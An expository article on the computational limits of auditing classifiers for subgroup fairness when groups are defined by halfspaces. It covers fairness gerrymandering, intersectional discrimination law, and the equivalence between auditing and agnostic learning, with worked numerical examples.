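# Computational limits on fairness auditing of subgroups defined by linear classifiers

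## What a subgroup fairness audit measures

A subgroup fairness audit checks whether a decision-making model treats any group in a very large collection differently from the population as a whole. The model may approve loans, shortlist job applicants or score defendants. The auditor has a sample of people, with their attributes and the decision each of them received. If the collection holds only a few groups, such as men, women and a handful of racial categories, the auditor can compare their acceptance rates. It is harder to audit the infinite collection of all groups that a linear rule over the attributes can pick out. An auditor can gather enough data to judge every group in this collection but, under standard assumptions from cryptography, cannot always search it in a reasonable time.

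### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example of why auditing a short list of groups is not enough. In the example, Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the population, and a model accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. The model accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so separate audits by race and by gender find no disparity, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen by design or by accident. They report violations of the same kind in models that they trained on real data with standard methods.

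A U.S. court faced the problem earlier, in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). Five Black women sued General Motors over a "last hired, first fired" layoff rule at its St. Louis plant, arguing that the rule carried forward the company's past refusal to hire Black women. The District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri would consider a claim of race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the judge took this to show that the seniority system did not perpetuate sex discrimination. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the essay that set out the idea of intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out that those women were white. The judge also worried that allowing combined claims would create new protected classes "governed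 only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit declined to adopt all of that reasoning in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), but upheld part of the result on other grounds. The Fifth Circuit later held that a lower court should have heard a plaintiff's claim of combined race and sex discrimination, according to *IV. The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination*, a review of such claims.

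*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) illustrates the General Motors case with a table of the same shape as the example above: 50 Black men, 50 white women, and nobody in the other two cells. In the actual case, the trial judge thought the race claim viable and dismissed it only so that the plaintiffs could join another suit against the company, so nobody established that Black workers as a whole had fared as well as white ones. The case still resembles the example in that the employer's treatment of women in general concealed its treatment of Black women.

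### Groups as halfspaces

Give each person two numbers: x₁ is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white person, and x₂ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Black women are then exactly the people for whom x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. A group of this form is a halfspace. With d attributes, a halfspace contains everyone for whom

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > t,

where the weights w and the threshold t are any real numbers. The boundary is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more, and it cuts the space of possible people in two.

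Any combination of yes/no attributes can be written as a halfspace in the same way. "Black, female and not over 40" becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ > 1.5, where x₃ marks people over 40. Halfspaces also include many groups that are not such combinations. The rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5 picks out everyone with at least two of three attributes, and another rule might use a weighted sum of income and age. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prefer to audit plain combinations because a linear group may lump together parts of several disadvantaged groups and leave it unclear whom to help.

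A halfspace with t = 0 is homogeneous, and its boundary passes through the origin. If the attributes are standard Gaussian (independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1), a homogeneous halfspace contains exactly half the population, whatever its weights. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) studies audits of this narrower class. Under the 0/1 coding above, no homogeneous halfspace isolates Black women, because it would need w₁ ≤ 0 to exclude Black men, w₂ ≤ 0 to exclude white women, and w₁ + w₂ > 0 to include Black women, and these three conditions can't all hold.

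The auditor checks halfspaces rather than every possible set of people because, as Kearns and colleagues argue, any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, and anyone can define that set after seeing the mistakes. A useful class has to contain groups like Black women without containing every set that can be defined after the fact.

### Size-weighted unfairness

To score a group g, Kearns and colleagues multiply its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and everyone's:

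u(g) = Pr(g) × |Pr(accept | g) − Pr(accept)|.

A model is γ-fair if no group in the class scores above γ. The worst unfairness, opt, is the highest score in the class. In the example, the overall acceptance rate is 1/2, Black women are 1/4 of the population, and their acceptance rate is 0, so their score is u = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

| Group | Share | Acceptance rate | Gap | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
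| Black people | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Black men | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Everyone except Black women | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Black men and white women together | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The measure ignores the direction of the gap, so a favoured group scores as high as an equally disfavoured one. A group and its complement always score the same, so reporting "everyone except Black women" identifies the same disparity as reporting Black women. The last row, the set of people the model accepts, is not a halfspace because its two parts sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that the best halfspace misclassifies a quarter of this pattern. So opt over halfspaces is 1/8, half of what an auditor would report if any set were allowed.

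Multiplying out the definition gives a form that Huang and Juba use as their starting point:

u(g) = |Pr(g and accept) − Pr(g) × Pr(accept)|.

Let G equal 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and let A equal 1 for accepted people and 0 for the rest. The expression inside the bars is E[GA] − E[G]E[A], the covariance of G and A, so u(g) is the absolute value of that covariance. It is zero exactly when membership and decision are independent. The absolute covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes/no variable is at most 1/2, so u(g) is at most 1/4. It equals 1/4 only when the group makes up half the population and consists of exactly the accepted people or exactly the rejected people. A score of 0.1 is therefore 40 percent of the maximum.

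Němeček and colleagues prove a related identity that is easier to picture: u(g) equals Pr(accept) × Pr(reject) times the difference between the group's share of the accepted people and its share of the rejected people. In the example, Black women are none of the accepted people and half of the rejected, so u(g) is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, as before. Two shares cannot differ by more than 1, so u(g) is never above Pr(accept) × Pr(reject). If a lender accepts 5 percent of applicants, u(g) therefore cannot exceed 0.0475 for any group, and a tolerance that is strict for a model that accepts half of applicants may be lax for one that accepts few.

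Acceptance rates are not always the right comparison, because groups may differ in how many of their members merit acceptance. The false positive version looks only at people whose true outcome y is negative (y = 0), for example borrowers who would default, and asks how often the model accepts them anyway:

u_FP(g) = Pr(g and y = 0) × |Pr(accept | g, y = 0) − Pr(accept | y = 0)|.

This equals Pr(y = 0) times the ordinary u(g) computed on the negative cases alone, so results about one version carry over to the other. If a coin flip decides each true outcome in the example, the false positive rate is 1/2 for men, women, Black people and white people, and 0 for Black women. The score for Black women is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. Unlike an audit of acceptance rates, this audit requires data on true outcomes.

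### Why size enters the measure

An auditor can estimate a group's acceptance rate only from its members in the sample, and a small group has few there. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, another case that Crenshaw examines, the court limited a Black woman's statistical evidence to data on qualified Black women. There were two fewer Black women among the supervisors than expected, and the court refused to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

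Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, worked out how many samples an audit needs if it does not weight gaps by group size. With N equally common groups, any test that can tell whether the largest unweighted gap is zero or at least ε needs on the order of N/ε² samples. Eighteen yes/no attributes give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 groups, one for each combination of all eighteen values. With ε = 0.02, the formula gives about 655 million people, ignoring constant factors.

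Weighting by group size keeps the sampling error small even for rare groups. In a sample of n people, a group with population share p has about np members, so the error in its estimated acceptance rate is of order 1/√(np). Multiplying by p shrinks both the group's score and the error, which becomes of order √(p/n) and so never exceeds order 1/√n.

Weighting by group size shrinks real disparities too. Since u(g) cannot exceed the group's share of the population, a group of under 2 percent can never score 0.02, however large the disparity. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) makes this objection with the example of a model that accepts 80 percent of a majority and 10 percent of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its score is 0.175. If it is 1 percent, its score falls to about 0.007, although the gap between the minority's rate and the overall rate grows from 35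 to 69 percentage points. The paper concludes that the measure fails to give minority groups the protection that intersectional scholars had asked for.

The General Motors figures show that the objection applies to real cases. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, the St. Louis plant had 8,561 workers before the layoff of January 1974, including 155 Black women. After the layoff, 6,378 workers remained, or 74.5 percent, but only one of the Black women kept her job. Multiplying the 74-percentage-point gap in retention by the group's 1.8 percent share of the workforce gives a u of about 0.013, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.02 would have passed the layoff.

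Other measures face the same shortage of data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) observes that as groups become finer, the uncertainty in a disparity eventually exceeds the disparity. It proposes counting only the part of each disparity that sampling error cannot explain, but acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can still go uncertified. The practical remedy is to list the small groups that matter and collect extra data about them, since an auditor does not have to search for groups that are already listed.

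### What the auditor sees and what it must deliver

Kearns and colleagues describe each person by protected attributes x, unprotected attributes x′ and a true outcome y. The model may use both x and x′. The auditor receives x, y and the model's decision for each person in a random sample. It does not see x′ and may not know that x′ exists; their example is consumer data that a credit scoring company has bought. Two people with identical x can therefore receive opposite decisions, so the decisions look partly random to the auditor even if the model is deterministic. The auditor can still measure u(g), which depends only on who belongs to the group and who gets accepted, but it cannot assume that a simple rule over x explains the decisions.

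The audit uses two thresholds, γ and a lower one, γ′. If some group scores above γ, the auditor must, with probability at least 1 − δ, name a group that scores at least γ′. If no group scores above γ′, it must answer "fair". If the highest score falls between the two thresholds, either answer is acceptable. With γ = 0.1 and γ′ = 0.05, the auditor must name a group for the model that accepts only Black men and white women, whose worst score is 0.125. It must answer "fair" for the General Motors layoff if no group there fared worse than Black women. The definition also limits running time to a polynomial in 1/γ′ and log(1/δ). Here, an efficient auditor must also run in time polynomial in the number of attributes d.

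A group that the auditor names in this way is a certificate of unfairness. Anyone can check it on fresh data, because estimating the score of one fixed group to within ε takes a sample on the order of 1/ε² people, or 2,500 for ε = 0.02, regardless of the number of attributes or how the auditor found the group. A verdict of "fair" provides no such group to check, so it is only as reliable as the auditor's search.

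Hsu and colleagues call an audit constructive if it must produce a certificate identifying an unfairly treated group. A non-constructive audit only has to determine whether such a group exists. Every constructive audit also determines this, so a proof that non-constructive audits are infeasible also rules out constructive ones and is the stronger result.

Researchers also state an auditor's guarantee relative to opt. Huang and Juba use two parameters, α and ε, and require the auditor to output a group g with u(g) ≥ α × opt − ε. Setting α = 1 gives an additive guarantee, where the group's score is at most ε below opt. Setting ε = 0 gives a multiplicative guarantee, where the score is at least α × opt. If opt is 0.125, an auditor with an additive error of 0.02 must find a group that scores at least 0.105, while an auditor with a factor of one half must find one that scores at least 0.0625.

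When disparities are small, an additive guarantee can be meaningless even though a multiplicative one is not. Suppose that opt is 0.013, as in the General Motors figures. An additive error of 0.02 then guarantees nothing, because a group with no disparity satisfies it, while a factor of one half still requires a score of at least 0.0065. Because the score cannot exceed 1/4, an additive error of 0.25 guarantees nothing for any model.

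### How much data an audit needs

An auditor can reliably find the worst-treated group only if the sample is large enough to identify it. With so many groups, some might look badly treated by chance alone. For groups defined by combinations of yes/no attributes, *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) shows that this danger is modest. Each of d attributes can be required, forbidden or ignored, which makes at most 3^d groups, or about 387 million for d = 18. The chance that a sample misleads about any one group falls exponentially with the size of the sample, so protecting against all 3^d groups at once adds only a term proportional to log(3^d), and therefore to d, to the required sample size.

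Because there are infinitely many halfspaces, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces a count of them. It is the largest number of points from which the class can pick out every possible subset. In the plane, lines can pick out all eight subsets of the three corners of a triangle. They cannot do this for any set of four points, and the four corners in the gerrymandering example are one such case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* shows more generally that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two sets whose convex hulls overlap, and no halfspace can separate those sets. The VC dimension of halfspaces is therefore d + 1. For homogeneous halfspaces it is at most d, as *Answer or Abstain* (2026) records.

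Kearns and colleagues use this to show that, for one fixed model, a sample of about d/ε² people, up to constants and logarithms, is enough to put the measured u(g) within ε of its true value for every halfspace at once. The required sample therefore doubles when the number of attributes doubles, and quadruples when ε is halved. Their experiments audited 18 protected attributes. With d = 18 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 18/0.0004 = 45,000 people (47,500 using d + 1). Constants may make the requirement several times larger, and *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) studies the exact rate for halfspaces. In either case, a large lender or employer could supply the records.

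With those records, the auditor can compute the score of any proposed halfspace in one pass through the data and be confident that the result is close to the true value. If the attributes are continuous, though, halfspaces can divide 45,000 people in 18 dimensions in roughly 10⁶⁸ different ways, which is too many to try. The auditor therefore needs a way to find the worst group without trying every halfspace. This problem is equivalent to learning a linear rule from noisy labels, which is well studied in machine learning.

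## Why auditing is equivalent to learning from noisy labels

A learning algorithm receives examples, each with attributes and a yes/no label, and outputs a rule that predicts the label from the attributes. The simplest theory assumes that one rule in a known class, such as the halfspaces, produced every label, so the algorithm only has to find that rule or something close to it. In the early 1990s David Haussler, and also Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie, dropped this assumption and called the result agnostic learning. Under the usual definition, given in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (Feldman, 2009), the algorithm must output a rule whose error is at most ε above the lowest error of any rule in the class, whatever process produced the labels.

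Agnostic learning amounts to learning from adversarially noisy labels. If the best halfspace gets 44 percent of labels wrong, one can think of the labels as that halfspace's predictions with 44 percent of them flipped. The flips may depend on people's attributes in any pattern, including one that makes many poor halfspaces look almost as good as the best. Noise that flipped each label by an independent coin toss would be milder.

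Weak agnostic learning requires less accuracy than standard agnostic learning. Its definition uses two advantages over guessing, a and b, where b is smaller than a. If some rule in the class has accuracy of at least 1/2 + a, the algorithm must output a rule with accuracy of at least 1/2 + b. For example, with a = 0.06 and b = 0.01, the algorithm must reach 51 percent whenever some halfspace reaches 56 percent. If no halfspace does, it may output anything. Kearns and colleagues also require the output to belong to the class, because their auditor has to name a group in the class.

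### The model's decision as a label

To turn an audit into a learning problem, the auditor treats the model's decision as the label and the protected attributes as the input. Each group defines two prediction rules. One predicts acceptance for members and rejection for everyone else, and the other predicts the reverse. If either rule matches the decisions more often than chance, group membership is related to the decisions, and the auditor has found a disparity.

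Suppose a lender accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 300 applicants belong to some halfspace group:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Outside the group | 380 | 320 | 700 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The group's acceptance rate is 40 percent, compared with 50 percent overall, so u = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The rule "reject members, accept everyone else" matches the decisions for 180 rejected members and 380 accepted non-members. That is 560 decisions, an accuracy of 56 percent.

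Hsu and colleagues prove an exact identity between the two numbers. With G for membership and A for acceptance, as before, it reads

Pr(G = A) = Pr(G = 1) Pr(A = 1) + Pr(G = 0) Pr(A = 0) + 2 Cov(G, A).

The first two terms sum to the agreement expected if membership and decision were independent. The covariance appears twice because the proportions of accepted members and rejected non-members each exceed their expected values by Cov(G, A). Since u(g) is the absolute value of the covariance, it equals half the distance between actual and chance agreement.

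If the model accepts half of all people, the chance agreement is 1/2 for a group of any size. The group or its complement then agrees with the decisions at a rate of exactly 1/2 + 2u. For the lender this is 0.5 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.56, which matches the count. The most accurate halfspace is therefore the most unfairly treated one. If the best accuracy is 1/2 + a and a weak learner finds a halfspace with accuracy 1/2 + b, the auditor finds a group with b/a of the worst unfairness.

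### The equivalence theorem

Kearns and colleagues had proved the equivalence six years earlier, with looser constants. Their theorem applies to any distribution of people and any class that contains the complement of each of its groups, as the halfspaces do up to people exactly on the boundary. It covers models that accept exactly half of all people, and it has two directions:

- From learning to auditing: suppose a learner outputs a rule with accuracy 1/2 + γ − ε whenever some group in the class reaches 1/2 + γ. Then there is an auditor that names a group with unfairness of at least (γ − ε)/2 whenever some group exceeds γ.
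- From auditing to learning: suppose an auditor names a group with unfairness γ/2 − ε whenever some group has unfairness γ/2. Then there is a learner that outputs a rule with accuracy 1/2 + γ/2 − ε whenever some group reaches 1/2 + γ.

The proof of the first direction starts from a group with unfairness γ. Either this group or its complement predicts the decisions with accuracy at least 1/2 + γ, so the learner must return a rule that is nearly as accurate. The rule's advantage over guessing comes partly from the people it places inside the group and partly from those it places outside. One of these parts contributes at least half of the advantage, and that part gives a certificate with half the original group's unfairness.

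The identity shows that this factor of two comes from the proof, not the problem. In the lender's table, guessing would match 150 decisions inside the group and 350 outside, while the rule matches 180 and 380, a gain of 30 in each. Kearns and colleagues count only the gain inside the group when they derive accuracy from unfairness, so they guarantee a rule with only 53 percent accuracy, although one with 56 percent exists. A learner that returns a rule with 53 percent accuracy yields a certificate of 0.015. If the auditor instead asks for nearly 56 percent, it gets a certificate of nearly 0.03.

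The second direction, from learning to auditing, shows that auditing is hard. A learner can give the labels to an auditor as if they were a model's decisions. This is allowed because the definition requires the auditor to handle every model, including models that use attributes hidden from the auditor. The group the auditor returns, or that group's complement, is a rule that predicts the labels better than guessing. An efficient auditor for halfspaces would therefore give an efficient weak agnostic learner for halfspaces, which standard assumptions rule out on arbitrary data.

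The first direction is more encouraging in practice. Kearns and colleagues point out that heuristics such as logistic regression and boosting often find accurate rules in problems that are hard in the worst case. Whenever such a heuristic solves the learning problem on a data set, it also solves the auditing problem there.

### When the model does not accept half

Without the condition on the acceptance rate, the most accurate rule may be a useless certificate. For example, a lender might accept 5 percent of applicants, all from a group that makes up 20 percent of applicants. The group's acceptance rate is 25 percent, so its unfairness is 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.04, close to this lender's maximum of 0.0475. A rule that predicts acceptance for exactly this group is correct for the 5 percent who are accepted and the 80 percent outside the group, so its accuracy is 85 percent. Predicting rejection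 for everyone is 95 percent accurate. A learner that maximises accuracy would choose that rule, whose corresponding group is empty and has an unfairness of zero.

Weighting the errors solves this problem. The auditor assigns each accepted person a value of 0.95 and each rejected person a value of −0.05, then searches for the group with the largest average value over the whole population, counting people outside the group as zero. The empty group scores 0. The group of 20 percent scores 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.04, which is its unfairness. For any acceptance rate, the values are A − Pr(A = 1), and the average is the covariance of group membership and decision. A second search with the signs reversed finds disfavoured groups. Kearns and colleagues use this form, called cost-sensitive classification, in their training algorithm, and note that it is equivalent to agnostic learning up to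 polynomial factors in running time.

Auditing false positives means auditing acceptance rates among the people with negative outcomes, so the same theory applies. Kearns and colleagues obtain the same equivalence as a corollary, except that the model must now accept half of those people. In the gerrymandering example with coin-flip outcomes, Black women have an unfairness of 1/8 within the half of the population with negative outcomes. The rule "accept everyone except Black women" therefore agrees with 1/2 + 2/8 = 3/4 of the decisions in that half, as the equivalence implies.

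Discarding everyone with a positive outcome shrinks the sample and may change the distribution of attributes. If 10 percent of borrowers default, the audit can use only 4,500 of 45,000 loan records. An algorithm that relies on Gaussian data has no guarantee for the false positive audit unless the attributes are Gaussian among the defaulters, even if they are Gaussian in the whole population.

### Why reweighting fails on well-behaved data

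Efficient agnostic learners for halfspaces exist for Gaussian and similarly regular data. Hsu and colleagues explain why these learners did not serve as auditors on such data, even though the equivalence holds for each distribution separately.

Some learners guarantee an error of at most a constant multiple of the lowest error in the class. This is useful when the best halfspace is nearly perfect, but an audit usually involves halfspaces that are barely better than guessing. In the lender's table, the rule based on the group has an error of 44 percent. If no halfspace does better, a guarantee of twice the lowest error only ensures an error of at most 88 percent, while a coin flip has an error of 50 percent. Hsu and colleagues therefore require an additive guarantee, in which the learner's error exceeds the lowest by at most a fixed amount.

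Boosting is the standard way to turn a weak guarantee into a strong one. A boosting algorithm runs a weak learner many times and combines the resulting rules in a weighted vote. After each run, it gives more weight to the people whose labels the current vote gets wrong, so that errors on them count more in the next run. If the vote errs mostly on applicants with high incomes, the reweighted data overrepresent them and are no longer Gaussian. A weak learner that works only on Gaussian data then has no guarantee from the second run onwards.

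### A grid over group sizes

Hsu and colleagues avoid boosting by comparing only groups of the same size. If every candidate group contains 30 percent of the population, the chance-agreement term in their identity is the same for each, even if the model's overall acceptance rate is not 50 percent. Ranking the groups by agreement therefore ranks them by the signed gap in acceptance rates, from the most favoured group, which has the highest agreement, to the most disfavoured, which has the lowest. The auditor runs the learner once on the decisions and once on the reversed decisions, then keeps the group with the larger gap. An error of 2ε in agreement becomes an error of only ε in unfairness.

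The auditor does not know the size of the worst group in advance, so it repeats this search over a grid of sizes. A grid from 5 to 95 percent in steps of one percentage point has 91 sizes and requires 182 runs of the learner. If the size of the worst halfspace falls between two grid points, shifting its boundary to reach one of them would change the membership of at most 1 percent of the population. Hsu and colleagues show that this changes the unfairness by at most twice that share, or 0.02. Steps of a tenth of a percentage point would reduce this limit to 0.002 but require about ten times as many runs.

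The argument requires a halfspace's size to change continuously as its boundary moves, which holds for Gaussian data but not for yes/no attributes. In the population of four equal groups defined by race and gender, every halfspace has a size of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so none matches a grid point at 30 percent.

The data distribution stays the same throughout the search, and the auditor assumes nothing about the model. However, it needs a learner with a small additive error for halfspaces of a prescribed size, and efficient learners of this kind are known only in special cases.

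### Relabelling instead of reweighting

Boosting can also leave the distribution of people unchanged. Kalai and Kanade, in *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting*, do this by altering labels at random. Where an ordinary boosting algorithm would give a person a weight of 0.4, theirs keeps the person's label with probability 0.4 and otherwise replaces it with a coin flip. Every rule is equally likely to match a coin flip, so on average the person counts 0.4 times as much towards any rule's score, as under reweighting. Every person still appears as often as before, so Gaussian data remain Gaussian.

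In each round, the algorithm keeps the labels of everyone the current vote gets wrong and randomises more labels among those it gets right with confidence. It then runs the weak learner on the new labels and adds to the vote either the resulting rule or the reverse of the current vote, whichever does better on those labels. The reversed vote is needed because the labels are arbitrary, so the weak learner may find nothing even though the current vote is still far from the best rule. In that case, the reversed vote beats guessing on the new labels.

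Kalai and Kanade measure success by correlation, which is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect rule scores 1. They assume a weak learner that always achieves some fixed fraction f of the best correlation in the class, up to a small error, on one distribution of people. After about 29/(f²ε²) rounds, the vote comes within roughly ε of the best correlation. Feldman independently proved a similar theorem with a different relabelling scheme, and *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) confirms that Feldman's scheme also needs a weak learner for only one distribution.

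When the model accepts half of all people, correlation is four times unfairness, so an auditor that always finds a fraction f of the worst unfairness is a weak learner of the kind that Kalai and Kanade require. This also holds for unbalanced labels, because the learner can also try the rules "accept everyone" and "reject everyone". On Gaussian data, an efficient auditor that always found even a hundredth of the worst unfairness would therefore yield an efficient learner that predicts nearly as well as the best halfspace. If no efficient algorithm can learn that well, no efficient auditor can guarantee finding even that fraction.

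Random relabelling can also remove the condition that the model accept half of all people. For the lender that accepts 5 percent, the auditor keeps every acceptance and a random one in 19 rejections, and replaces the other rejections with coin flips. Then 5 percent of applicants have a kept acceptance, 5 percent a kept rejection and 90 percent a coin flip, so half of the new labels are acceptances. This divides every group's unfairness by 1.9, so the ranking of groups stays the same. The group with an unfairness of 0.04 now has 0.021, so the auditor needs more data to detect it.

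Audits based on relabelling need a lot of data. According to *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026), Kalai and Kanade's method needs on the order of 1/(f⁴ε⁴) examples, or 160,000 for f = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. A later method by Ghai and Singh needs on the order of 1/(f³ε³), or 8,000 for the same values, but assumes a weak learner that is not tied to one distribution.

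The output is also a weighted vote of rules, which need not be a halfspace. In the gerrymandering example, three rules could vote with equal weight: "Black or female", "not both Black and female", and "nobody". The majority then selects Black men and white women, exactly the people the model accepts. This set has an unfairness of 1/4, while the worst halfspace has 1/8. The auditor has found a real disparity, but can't tell from the vote which halfspace is treated unfairly, or whether any is. The vote is more informative when its accuracy is close to 1/2, because then no halfspace can do much better, and the auditor can rule out large disparities over halfspaces for a model that accepts half of all people.

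Boosting also cannot make a learner detect weaker patterns than it already can. Some weak learners work only when the best correlation exceeds a threshold, and boosting brings such a learner to within that threshold of the best correlation, but no closer. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no general method can lower the threshold. For every threshold, it constructs a class of rules that can be weakly learned efficiently just above the threshold but not at it. The class is artificial, so the question remains open for halfspaces, but the result means that an auditor for large disparities does not automatically provide one for small disparities.

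### Training a fair model requires audits

A developer could satisfy the fairness condition without any audit by accepting everyone, since every group would then have the same acceptance rate. It is harder to train a model that is both accurate and fair to every group in the class. Kearns and colleagues describe this training as a game between a Learner, who chooses a model, and an Auditor, who chooses a group and says whether its false positive rate is too high or too low. The Learner's loss is the model's error plus a penalty proportional to the amount by which the group's unfairness exceeds the tolerance γ.

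The Auditor's best move is to name the group with the largest unfairness, so each of its turns is an audit. The Learner then solves a cost-sensitive learning problem. If the Auditor has named a group whose false positive rate is too low, the penalty for accepting people with negative outcomes falls for members of the group and rises for non-members. The Learner adds random noise to the accumulated penalties before choosing each model so that it doesn't overreact to the Auditor's latest move.

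After a polynomial number of rounds, the algorithm produces a model that makes each decision using one of the Learner's models, picked at random. Its error is within a small amount ν of the lowest error of any γ-fair mixture of models, and no group's unfairness exceeds γ by more than a constant times ν. The theorem assumes that both players can solve their problems exactly in every round. Without an efficient auditor, the algorithm may take more than polynomial time, even though the number of rounds is still polynomial.

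The same dependence appears for calibration, a different idea of fairness that applies to models that predict probabilities. When a calibrated predictor gives people a 70 percent chance of repaying a loan, 70 percent of them repay it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every sufficiently large group in a class. A multicalibrated predictor can still give groups different average scores if their outcomes differ, so it does not guarantee equal acceptance rates.

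To train such a predictor, their algorithm repeatedly finds a group on which the predictions are off and corrects them. Checking groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead construct labels from the predictor's errors. Any badly calibrated group correlates with these labels, which allows a weak agnostic learner to find a correction. The learner's output need not be a group in the class, because any rule that correlates with the errors can improve the predictor. In this respect, training is easier than a constructive audit, which must name a group.

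They also prove the converse. If some group in the class correlates with the outcomes, a multicalibrated predictor must also correlate with the outcomes, so any efficient algorithm for training such a predictor gives an efficient weak agnostic learner. Switching from acceptance rates to calibration therefore does not avoid the computational problem.

Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration. It requires only that the average prediction within each group be close to the group's average outcome. It also takes fewer calls to the weak learner. If the learner returns rules with correlation β and the permitted error is τ, the bounds that Casacuberta and colleagues cite for the number of calls grow as 1/β² for multiaccuracy and as 1/(τ²β⁴) for multicalibration. For β = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 400 calls for multiaccuracy and 16 million for multicalibration.

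Casacuberta and colleagues asked whether multiaccuracy is enough to recover a weak agnostic learner. If the best rule in the class has correlation c with the labels, predicting "yes" whenever a perfectly multiaccurate predictor gives a probability above 1/2 achieves correlation at least 2c − 1. This bound is useful only when c is above 1/2, and they constructed a case with c = 1/2 in which no way of using the predictions does better than guessing.

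In an audit, the labels are the model's decisions, and c is 4 × opt when the model accepts half of all people. An auditor could train a multiaccurate predictor of those decisions and check the predictor's output for a disparity, but the guarantee would cover only cases where opt exceeds 1/8. In the gerrymandering example, opt over halfspaces is exactly 1/8, so the guarantee would not cover it.

A multiaccurate predictor is enough for agnostic learning if it is also calibrated over the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group. Multiaccuracy forces the predictions away from 1/2 whenever some group correlates with the labels, since predicting 1/2 for everyone would get that group's average wrong. Calibration ensures that predictions away from 1/2 are informative. Casacuberta and colleagues show that answering "yes" wherever the predicted probability exceeds 1/2 is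 then nearly as accurate as the best rule in the class. The number of calls to the weak learner still grows only as 1/β², so a developer who has an efficient weak learner for the class can achieve agnostic learning with about as much computation as multiaccuracy alone requires.

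## Arbitrary data: large disparities that no efficient auditor can find

An auditor who assumes nothing about how attributes are distributed must handle any population, including one an adversary has designed to defeat the audit. Kearns and colleagues used their equivalence to prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, there are distributions of people on which no auditor can succeed in polynomial time, whether the audit compares acceptance rates or false positive rates. This result covers groups defined by halfspaces, by combinations of yes/no attributes, and by polynomial inequalities of bounded degree.

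Kearns and colleagues took their hardness results from learning theory rather than constructing hard distributions themselves, so the size of the hidden disparity and the strength of the assumption depend on which result one uses. Many of these results apply only to learners that must output a halfspace. They are enough for the theorem, because Kearns and colleagues require the auditor to name a group in the class. Stronger results are needed to show that an auditor also cannot efficiently find some other unfairly treated group, such as one defined by a vote of several halfspaces.

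### Auditors that must name a halfspace

Complexity theorists have known since the 1970s that finding the most accurate halfspace for a noisy sample is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem could be used to solve many other search problems that have no known efficient algorithm. If P ≠ NP, as is conjectured, no such algorithm exists. But finding an approximate answer might still have been easy. As late as 2002, the best hardness result ruled out only efficient algorithms that guarantee more than 84/85 of the best possible agreement with the labels.

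Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* that finding a halfspace that labels 51 percent of the examples correctly is NP-hard, even if some halfspace labels 99 percent correctly. The same holds if 99 and 51 percent are replaced by 1 − ε and 1/2 + ε, for any constant ε above zero. The result can hardly be improved, because either labeling everyone positive or labeling everyone negative is always correct for at least half the examples. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved it independently, and their version holds even when every attribute is yes/no.

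*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) strengthened this further. In its data, a conjunction, meaning a combination of yes/no attributes such as "Black and female", matches 1 − ε of the labels, yet finding any halfspace that matches 1/2 + ε of them is still NP-hard. The proof encodes an NP-hard puzzle in the data so that the first four moments of the attributes (averages, correlations and so on) are the same for both labels. If a halfspace spreads its weight evenly over many attributes, its weighted sum behaves like a bell curve that depends only on those moments, so it cannot separate the labels. A halfspace that beats guessing must therefore put heavy weight on a few attributes, and those weights reveal a partial solution to the puzzle.

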